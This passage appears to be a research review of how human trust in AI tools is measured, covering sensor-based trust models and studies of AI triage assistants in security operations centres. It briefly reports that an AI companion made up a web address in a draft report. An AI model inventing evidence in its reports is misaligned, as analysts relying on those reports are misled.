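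Each of the 12 participants came in on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language, but the experimenters didn't tell participants about these settings. Each day had six trials of six minutes. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants used a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system", which produced 2,304 ratings in total. The slider ratings matched scores on Jian's 12-item checklist, which participants filled in after each trial, fairly well (adjusted R² of 0.72).

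Rindfuss and colleagues computed about 680 features. For the heart, breathing, skin and eye features they tried eight ways of adjusting for a person's baseline, which brought the number of candidates to nearly 1,800. The table shows how many features the lasso kept in a model of the whole dataset:

| Source | Features | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and other task measures | 16 | 11 | 69% |
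| Background and personality questionnaires | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Blood oxygen in the brain, measured with infrared light | 360 | 157 | 44% |
| Skin conductance | 63 | 26 | 41% |
| Heart | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Breathing | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 125 | 35 | 28% |
| Eyes | 37 | 10 | 27% |

To test how well the models predicted trust, they set aside one random trial from every session, used the other five to select features and fit a weighted sum, and repeated this ten times. The models used 320 predictors on average. Adjusted R² was 0.83 on the training data, and Q² was 0.64 on the unseen trials, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the ten tests, the error for individual participants ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. It was largest for people whose trust changed sharply, but a live monitor would most need to detect those changes.

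A Q² of 0.64 is a good result for predicting new trials from people already in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the sensors contributed. For every test trial, the model had been trained on five others by the same person, with the same system, on the same day, and it also had the background questionnaires. With only 12 participants, 11 suitable questionnaire scores are enough to give each person their own baseline level of trust, and the model of the whole dataset kept 14. A forecast that repeated the person's average from the day's other five trials might have done well too, but Rindfuss and colleagues don't report that comparison. The task measures also included a rating, after each trial, of how much the participant had relied on the system. If the models used that rating, some of their success came from a second self-report.

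Rindfuss and colleagues tried leaving out all of one person's data. They report that predictions got worse because people differ so much, but they give no figure for the drop. The drop isn't surprising for a model with more than 25 predictors for every participant.

### Did gaze help?

The table isn't enough to determine this, because one feature kept by the lasso may matter more than fifty others. The 157 blood-oxygen features, for example, could largely duplicate one another. The direct test would be to remove the eye data and see how far Q² falls. Rindfuss and colleagues leave such tests to future work, partly because they think operators can't realistically wear all six sensors.

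*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to predict trust from gaze alone. Twenty-two people supervised four or eight simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. The system recommended flight paths, and every three minutes the recommendations switched between good and poor without warning. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 about once or twice a minute. Gibbs and colleagues split each person's ratings into "high" and "low" at that person's median, then tried to predict the category from a heat map of where the person had looked in the previous 30 seconds.

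The figures reported by Gibbs and colleagues contradict their conclusion that gaze can be used to classify trust. Their best classifier had an accuracy of 76%. It identified 100% of the low-trust cases, and 76% of the cases it labelled as low trust really were. These figures are compatible only if it labelled practically every case as low trust. About 76% of the cases were low trust, so a program that ignored the gaze data and always answered "low" would have done equally well. The same calculation for the other eight versions gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, which is what guessing achieves. Adding a pupil-based measure of mental effort made almost no difference. Faruqe and colleagues used equal numbers of "trust" and "distrust" cases, so a program that always gave the same answer would have been only 50% accurate on their data.

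Gibbs and colleagues found that gaze was more scattered when trust was low, but a difference between group averages can be real and still too small to classify a single half-minute of data. The low-trust group also had about three times as many heat maps, which by itself can make a group look more varied. These classifiers were trained on data from each person they were tested on. A model for new people "did not perform well", and the paper gives no score for it.

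*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging test on new people. Forty people read answers to health questions, written by professionals or a language model and sometimes falsely labelled, and rated their trust in each. A model using gaze, pupil size, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature reached an R² of 0.35 for people left out of its training, and classified trust as high or low with 73% accuracy. Whether 73% is good depends on how many ratings were high. If 70% were, the sensors would have added very little to always guessing "high". The R² is easier to interpret and suggests a modest signal that carries over from one person to another. But participants were judging a text, and their eyes may have responded to how it was written as well as to how much they believed it.

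*PPTP* offers a clearer comparison of signals, though without gaze. *PPTP* (2025) classified people's trust in a robot they worked with:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Muscle activity | 70.4% |
| Performance on the shared task | 73.1% |
| Heart | 77.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% |
| All three body signals | 78.5% |
| All three body signals and performance | 81.1% |

Combining the body signals raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over skin conductance alone, less than the results' standard deviation of about 3 points. Adding performance raised accuracy by another 2.6 points. On these figures, one wristband would be nearly as accurate as the full set of sensors.

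The experiment also shows how easily trust and workload can be confused. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task, and participants reported the least trust and mental load in the easiest condition and the most in the hardest. Skin conductance and heart activity respond to effort, so the model could have got many trust labels right by detecting how hard people were working.

### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

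Stites and colleagues looked for a single brain response that would indicate trust, instead of feeding hundreds of features into a model. Twenty-four employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States watched a simulated algorithm identify letters. The screen showed the true letter, S or H, in white and then the algorithm's answer in yellow, so participants could easily see every mistake. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in some blocks and 90% in others. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each answer, and averaging over many answers removed most of the unrelated activity.

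Between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds after an answer, the brain's response was larger for errors than for correct answers. The difference was clear for the algorithm with 90% reliability but not statistically significant for the one with 60%. Participants also said they trusted the 90% algorithm more, so both the brain response and the ratings varied with reliability.

That doesn't show that the response measures trust, because brains respond in a similar way to any rare event a person is watching for, and errors were rarer with the better algorithm. If the response reflected trust, it should also have distinguished people who trusted a given algorithm more from those who trusted it less. Stites and colleagues calculated 12 correlations of this kind, for three brain responses in four blocks, and only one was significant (r = −0.49, published p = 0.032). That p-value is only partly corrected for the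 number of tests, and correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19. In that correlation, people with a larger response to errors trusted the algorithm less, whereas a similar earlier experiment by de Visser and colleagues had linked more trust to a larger response, though in a different brain response.

Stites and colleagues had much better control over what participants saw than Gibbs and colleagues had with their drones, but their experiment was less realistic. Participants made no decisions about the algorithm's answers and lost nothing when it was wrong. They also knew the right answer before the algorithm gave its own. An analyst who sees a false "harmless" verdict usually doesn't know the right answer, and so may not feel any surprise for the electrodes to record.

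### Trust as a hidden state

A weighted sum of features treats each time window separately, but trust carries over from one moment to the next. Hidden-state models include this carry-over. They treat trust as a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that shifts as evidence comes in. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use an update rule that, in its simplest form, is

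T_next = A × T + B × P + G

T is current trust on a scale from 0 to 100. P is how well the system has recently performed compared with expectations, positive if better and negative if worse. A sets how much of the current trust carries over, B sets how strongly performance changes it, and G is a constant term. A, B and G can take different values after good and bad performance, so the model can represent someone who loses trust quickly and gains it slowly. Extra rules keep T between 0 and 100.

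Suppose an analyst starts with a trust of 60, and let P be 1 when the triage tool is right and −1 when it is wrong. In this invented example, A is 0.95 and G is 2, while B is 5 after a success and 15 after a failure:

| Tool's verdict | Calculation | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 × 60 + 5 + 2 | 64.0 |
| Wrong | 0.95 × 64 − 15 + 2 | 47.8 |
| Right | 0.95 × 47.8 + 5 + 2 | 52.4 |

The failure costs about 16 points, and the next success restores fewer than 5.

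Williams and colleagues estimated the real values from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of search robots while also doing subtractions. Participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall counted as 5 points. The simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting. To calculate P, the researchers compared the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the session so far. They fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second.

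They sorted people into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with similar carry-over after good and bad performance; 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it; and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. But the fitted B for the pessimistic group is negative after both good and bad performance, which, taken literally, means these people trusted the robots less when the robots did better than expected. It seems more likely that their reports followed something other than the rate of finding survivors.

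Using a separate model for each group made the largest error for any participant smaller than using one model for everybody. The pessimistic and optimistic group models also had smaller maximum errors than the models fitted to individuals. That comparison is less fair, because the optimistic group had only about four members, and the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51. Williams and colleagues hope that a SOC-style supervisor new to the system could be assigned to a group instead of needing a personal model. They haven't tested this, because everyone in the test had also supplied training data.

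A model driven only by the system's record, like a trust formula that uses no data from the operator, always gives the same estimate for two people in the same group who start with the same trust and see the same results. Body signals could correct this. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, tried this with brain signals from ten people doing the same satellite task that Rindfuss and colleagues used. Their model compresses 372 EEG features into two numbers, combines these with a running estimate of the hidden state, and converts the result into a prediction of the slider rating that each participant gave every 30 seconds.

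| Model | Average correlation with ratings | Typical error (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, non-linear | 0.60 | 0.123 |
| Hidden state, linear | 0.49 | 0.128 |
| No memory of earlier windows | 0.36 | 0.170 |

Memory clearly helped. The non-linear version followed changes in trust better than the linear one, although the difference in typical error could be due to chance. The reported scores somewhat overstate how well the model would work as a live monitor, because it used later brain data to refine its estimates of earlier moments and always had training data from the person it was tested on.

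The typical error is about the same as in Rindfuss and colleagues' study, but a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to only about 36% of the variation in a person's ratings. This isn't a strict comparison, because the participants and sensors differed. The Q² of 0.64 was also calculated across all 12 participants together, so it partly reflects how well the model predicted that some people trust more than others, whereas Qin and colleagues calculated their correlations for each person separately.

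### From the laboratory to an alert screen

A SOC that adopted one of these models would first have to collect trust ratings from its analysts, which the sensors were meant to replace. Each participant in Rindfuss and colleagues' study gave 192 ratings over four days, and each model was trained on 160 of them. Unless a model works on people it wasn't trained on, every new analyst would need a similar calibration period, and probably another after a major change to the tool or the screen.

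The labels also limit what a model can learn. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that slider ratings are not an objective measure of trust. If an analyst habitually leaves the slider near the middle, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will predict the middle, even on days when the analyst accepts every verdict without reading it. The loan study showed that self-reports can fail to reflect a large difference in over-reliance between two interfaces, and a model trained on those reports would fail to detect it too. Training on acceptances and overrides instead would bring back the problem that behaviour is ambiguous evidence of trust.

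Workload is easier to deal with, because experimenters can vary it separately. Gibbs and colleagues' missions rightly combined light and heavy workloads with good and poor recommendations. A SOC could vary queue length and the tool's accuracy in the same way. If estimated trust falls when the queue grows but the analysts' own ratings do not, the model is probably detecting workload. Rindfuss and colleagues concede that some of their measures, such as time spent on the map, can't be separated from workload.

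Even a model that passed this test on drones or satellites would need new training for alerts. A 45-second window covers a whole decision about a satellite image but perhaps only a small part of an hour-long investigation. Hidden-state models based on performance are also harder to apply, because they update trust after each success or failure, and analysts often never learn whether the tool succeeded. These models would have to update trust based on what the analyst had seen, such as a colleague reopening a closed alert, rather than on the tool's actual record.

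A useful trial in a SOC would leave out one analyst at a time, fit each model to the others' data and predict the left-out analyst's trust ratings. It should compare at least three models: one that always predicts the average rating, one that uses only the clicks the alert software already logs, and one that adds gaze or wristband data. If the sensor data doesn't clearly improve predictions for left-out analysts over clicks alone, the SOC has little reason to buy the sensors.

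## Evidence from working security teams

Most studies of working security teams rely on the clicks that alert software already logs, along with interviews and surveys. The participants are professionals who judge real alerts or use real tools, so the results apply more directly to SOCs than those of experiments with drones or satellite images. But none of the studies below combined a validated trust questionnaire with a record of what analysts did, so they provide more evidence about reliance than about trust.

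### Speed and accuracy in the phishing trial

Bono's trial, whose planted errors showed how a false "not malicious" verdict misleads analysts, also measured speed and accuracy. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, but the analysts came from outside the company. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 judged the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it had flagged came first.
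- 59 had the flagged emails first but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had chosen the order.

Participants worked on a survey platform instead of a live queue, and they had screenshots and text files instead of working links. Their emails came from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious.

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This is a calculation for an arrangement in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. About one email in eight was malicious, so removing the other seven would speed up the search even if the verdicts had no effect on anyone's judgement. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts judged all 25 emails in their queue, those with verdicts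 took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes for the whole queue.)

The gain in accuracy comes from the same calculation, in which the F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. This score combines the share of attacks that analysts catch with the share of their "malicious" verdicts that are right. But the agent made no mistakes on these emails, so analysts who saw only the ones it flagged could not have raised a false alarm.

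Bono also estimated the results for an agent that catches only 80% of attacks. Analysts confirmed 88% of the attacks it flagged, so together they would catch about 70% (0.80 × 0.88), compared with 79% for the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience. If the analysts also reviewed the emails that the agent labelled harmless, and caught 54% of its misses, as in the trial, the total would be about 81%. Closing emails automatically is therefore safe only if the agent rarely misses an attack.

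Bono writes that he planted errors to measure the agent's effect on "trust and diligence", but no participant rated their trust. He also told participants beforehand how accurate the agent was, so an analyst who followed its verdicts may simply have believed those figures. In a working SOC, trust would also depend on months of experience with the tool.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an AI companion in daily use at a university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts during the 14-month study and built the companion based on the work they saw. It looked up the evidence for an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read data but not change anything, and an analyst still had to close every ticket (the SOC's record of an alert).

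For the last four months, use of the companion was optional for analysts whom the managers considered experienced. Six used it, on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. They reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action and usually filed the rest of the draft almost unchanged. A SOC that measured only how much of the draft analysts kept would overestimate how far they accepted the companion's judgement.

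The published counts imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the companion's verdicts, making 34 of them milder, but never overturned any of its 38 "harmless" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently rechecked the verdicts, so the table would look the same if the companion and the analyst had both missed an attack. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, because the analysts edited its reports and caught some of its mistakes. Those corrections mostly show that analysts questioned its alarms, whereas the dangerous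 errors in Bono's trial came from accepting false reassurance.

Many of the changed verdicts reflected local knowledge rather than distrust. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that analysts closed as harmless, 15 concerned the same service, which lets outsiders reach a private computer over the internet. Attackers use it, but so do students with hobby projects. The analysts knew how common student use was on their network, but the companion had no way to look that up. An override rate would count all 15 as disagreements with the companion, even if the analysts thought its investigation was excellent.

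The logs contain few signs of active checking. Analysts sent the companion a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In one of those messages, an analyst asked where a web address came from, which revealed that the companion had made it up. Analysts could also check the evidence without sending a message, since the interface displayed the result of every lookup.

At first, analysts used the companion for only three tickets in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on how easily analysts can verify the output.

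That is plausible, but analysts already had to put such screenshots in their own reports, so the new feature saved them work whether or not it made them trust the companion more. The researchers also changed the layout of the reports during those months.

The same doubt applies to their finding about customisation. Analysts could rewrite the companion's instructions, and the median similarity between draft and final report was 98% when they had done so and 70% with the original instructions. The researchers interpret this as growing comfort with trusting the AI. But a draft in the analyst's preferred layout also needs fewer edits, regardless of how much the analyst trusts its content.

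*Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) describes a similar project in a company's SOC, where two researchers spent six months and built tools with the analysts. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said they used the tools when they needed to, which suggests selective reliance, but the paper gives no usage logs to confirm it.

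### Correct verdicts without correct explanations

An analyst who agrees with a correct verdict may not have understood the evidence. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives a reason to think so. In the study, 12 full-time analysts reviewed six cases from their own SOC, in the German-speaking part of Europe. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

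| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, correct explanation | 22 | 31% |
| Right verdict, wrong or vague explanation | 35 | 48% |
| Right verdict, no explanation | 3 | 4% |
| Wrong verdict or no verdict | 12 | 17% |

The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. In one case, ordinary work by software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain it. Some said the activity simply felt normal.

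Participants' confidence did not indicate how well they understood. One of the three weakest participants was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes without looking at details such as the addresses involved. The strongest participants compared several log fields and checked them against the SOC's database of its own computers.

The 31% figure may underestimate what the analysts knew. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly, and most participants said they had too little time. The 83% figure is also uncertain, because a table in the paper classifies one case as a false alarm while a footnote calls it a true one. If the footnote is right, the share of correct verdicts falls to 75%.

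Since no AI took part, the study can't show how analysts reason when a tool advises them, but it does show that a correct decision is weak evidence of an informed one. If a tool had given the right verdict in every case and the analysts had decided as they did, a log would contain 60 agreements. In 38 of them, the analyst would have given no adequate reason. Counting all 60 as informed trust would give nearly three times the true number.

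Explanations from the tool might help, but they can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), based on a survey of 248 SOC professionals and 24 interviews, found that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

When a companion drafts reports, it is harder to measure how well analysts understand the alerts. A supervisor can read a report an analyst wrote and see whether they understood the cause of the alert. In Banstola and colleagues' SOC, 35 of the 108 closing reports reproduced the draft essentially word for word, so a good explanation in one of them may reflect only the language model's writing. A SOC could ask analysts to explain a few verdicts each week before they see the draft.

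### What practitioners say about AI and how they use it

Security professionals often say they distrust language models but use them anyway. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit between December 2022 and September 2025. Of 58 opinions about the tools' reliability, 55 were negative, yet 200 of the 373 posts about adoption reported active use.

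The two groups of posts may come from different people, and Nath and colleagues could not verify that the writers worked in security. Still, the reported uses help explain the contrast. Of the uses people said they had adopted, 28% were writing scripts and search queries, 26% were reports and documentation, and only 18% were triage and incident response. An analyst can run a script to see whether it works, but confirming that an alert is harmless may take as long as investigating it without help. People can therefore have little trust in a model and still find it worth using where mistakes are easy to spot.

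Usage logs show a similar pattern. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to Banstola and colleagues' summary of that study, the analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

Surveys also record people's stated attitudes, but many come from companies that sell AI to SOCs. Prophet Security, one such company, surveyed 250 security professionals for *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, which names privacy and explainability as the main barriers to trust. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* reports that, in a test of another vendor's tool, Dropzone AI, 94% of participants said using it had improved their view of AI in cybersecurity. This doesn't show whether they would notice when the tool was wrong.

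Survey answers about autonomy also depend on what people count as an action. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 86% of security professionals do not let AI take even small remediation steps without human oversight. Closing an alert is not remediation, so someone whose SOC let Microsoft's agent close alerts about emails it judged harmless could truthfully be among the 86%, even though a wrongly closed alert might give an attacker a way in.

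### Signals in ordinary logs

A SOC could study reliance with records it already keeps, or could easily start to keep:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's verdict and the analyst's final verdict | Agreement and overrides | Whether the analyst reached the verdict independently |
| The draft report and the filed report | What the analyst kept, deleted or added | Whether the analyst checked the text they kept |
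| Searches and log pages opened | Whether the analyst looked for evidence | Whether they read and understood it |
| Messages to the tool | Requests for evidence, corrections | Checks the analyst made without asking |
| Times of opening and closing | How long the ticket was open | How much of that time the analyst spent on it |
| Tickets handled without the tool | How often analysts avoid it | Whether they distrust it or don't need it |

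The closed ticket alone is not enough, because it contains only what the analyst chose to file. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets and closed the alerts as harmless. Someone who read only those tickets would see a confident verdict and might assume the tool had reported high confidence too. The SOC has to save the tool's original output, including its machine confidence, before anyone edits it.

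The time measurements need similar caution. Tickets handled with the companion took between 2.2 minutes and about five days to close, because the timer kept running while analysts dealt with other alerts and after their shifts ended. No system recorded when analysts started work on tickets without the companion, so the researchers' estimate that it saved its main users 30% to 50% of their time relies on what the analysts remembered or guessed.

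Voluntary use also makes the logs harder to interpret. If analysts use a tool only for routine alerts, they will often agree with it, and the agreement rate will be a poor guide to how they would treat its verdicts on difficult ones. A SOC could correct for this by showing the tool's verdict on a random selection of alerts and hiding it on the rest, as Bono did with whole groups of analysts. Comparing decisions on the two sets would show how much the verdicts changed them.

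### Finding out which verdicts were right

Logs can show whether an analyst agreed with a tool, but seldom whether either was right. A correctly closed alert looks the same as a missed attack until the intruder does something noticeable, which may take months or never happen. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of the 250 professionals in Prophet Security's survey said an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. Such incidents reveal only the misses that somebody eventually discovered.

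Quality checks on closed alerts could supply some of the missing outcomes. Each week the SOC would reopen a random sample of closed alerts, and experienced analysts would reinvestigate them without seeing the earlier verdicts. The sample must be fairly large because missed attacks are rare. If reviewers recheck 300 closures thoroughly and find no attack, the SOC can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its closures were wrong, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a day, a 1% error rate could still mean 100 missed attacks a day.

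Reviewers make mistakes too. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate incidents, the more senior analysts who handle escalated alerts typically recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and 70% to 80% of false alarms when they are short of time and information. At those rates, if they reviewed 1,000 closed alerts that included five missed attacks, they would find four or five of the attacks but also wrongly flag 200 to 300 harmless alerts. The SOC would then need a second, slower investigation to separate the real attacks from the false alarms before using the results to judge the tool or its analysts.

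Reviewers could find more errors by concentrating on alerts where the tool was unsure or the analyst disagreed with it. They should still recheck some alerts where the tool was confident and the analyst agreed, because Betthauser and colleagues' model made many of its worst mistakes with high confidence. The SOC would then weight each group's error rate by its share of all closures to estimate the overall error rate.

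Another option is to use alerts with known causes. Moosmann and colleagues checked cases from a few weeks earlier against incident records, then showed them to analysts who were unlikely to remember them. A SOC could do the same with confirmed attacks and attach a false "harmless" verdict to some, as Bono did. If the analysts also gave a verdict before seeing the tool's, the SOC could calculate appropriate-reliance ratios for its own staff.

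Reviewers can also examine the reasoning in a closing report. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to find weaknesses in SOC reports. In one example, it flags a report where an alert is dismissed because "this poses no issue", with no explanation of how the affected system is used. Such a check can quickly find unsupported closures, but a well-argued report can still have the wrong verdict.

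### Consent and workplace surveillance

Managers could also use records that show whether analysts rely too much on a tool to rank those analysts. Banstola and colleagues limited this risk by getting approval from a university ethics board and verbal consent from analysts, making use of the companion voluntary, and letting only the research team, not managers, read its logs. This privacy may have made analysts more candid. One asked the companion for a joke, and others told it bluntly that it had made mistakes.

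Half of the cybersecurity professionals in a study covered by IT Pro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* said that their organisation holds human decision-makers ultimately accountable when an action recommended by AI goes wrong. Fear of blame can affect how often analysts override a tool, so a SOC manager who used records of analysts' overrides to assign blame would change the behaviour that the records were meant to measure.

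Removing names offers little protection in a small team. Moosmann and colleagues say the typical SOC has two to ten people, and co-workers could easily recognise the only analyst who works on Sunday nights. A SOC could instead report results only for the whole team, keep individual records out of performance reviews and delete them after a fixed period.

European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because refusing might harm their position at work. An employer in the EU would therefore normally need another legal basis for the monitoring, and would have to show that it collects no more data than the purpose requires.

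### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Eye trackers and wristbands raise a further legal problem. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether this ban covers a model that estimates an analyst's trust depends on the data the model uses and on whether trust counts as an emotion.

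The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance would very probably qualify, but a list of accepted and rejected verdicts would not. Mouse movements are less clear, but they could also count because the guidelines treat a person's way of typing as biometric.

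It is less clear whether trust is an emotion. The Act lists happiness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions, but not trust, and it excludes physical states such as fatigue. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so a vendor could argue that its model falls outside the ban. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as an intention. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions.

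A vendor couldn't safely rely on the "trust" label alone. If a model detected anxiety or frustration from skin conductance and then converted the result into a trust score, it would still be inferring an emotion. Many of the sensor models learn from signals that respond to stress, so a regulator could reasonably ask what they detect.

The safety exception would apply to few SOCs. The guidelines restrict it to protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud is not enough. A team that protects hospital equipment would have a better case than one that protects a retailer's customer records, but it would still have to show that monitoring its analysts' emotions was necessary for patients' safety.

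The Act exempts AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The research exemption could therefore cover a university testing a gaze-based trust model in its laboratory, but not a company using the same model on its night shift.

A system that used no biometric data would fall outside this ban, but other requirements of the Act could still apply. The Act also classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. A model that scored individual analysts from their clicks could fall into that category, but no such model is needed to count how often the whole team overrides its triage tool each month.
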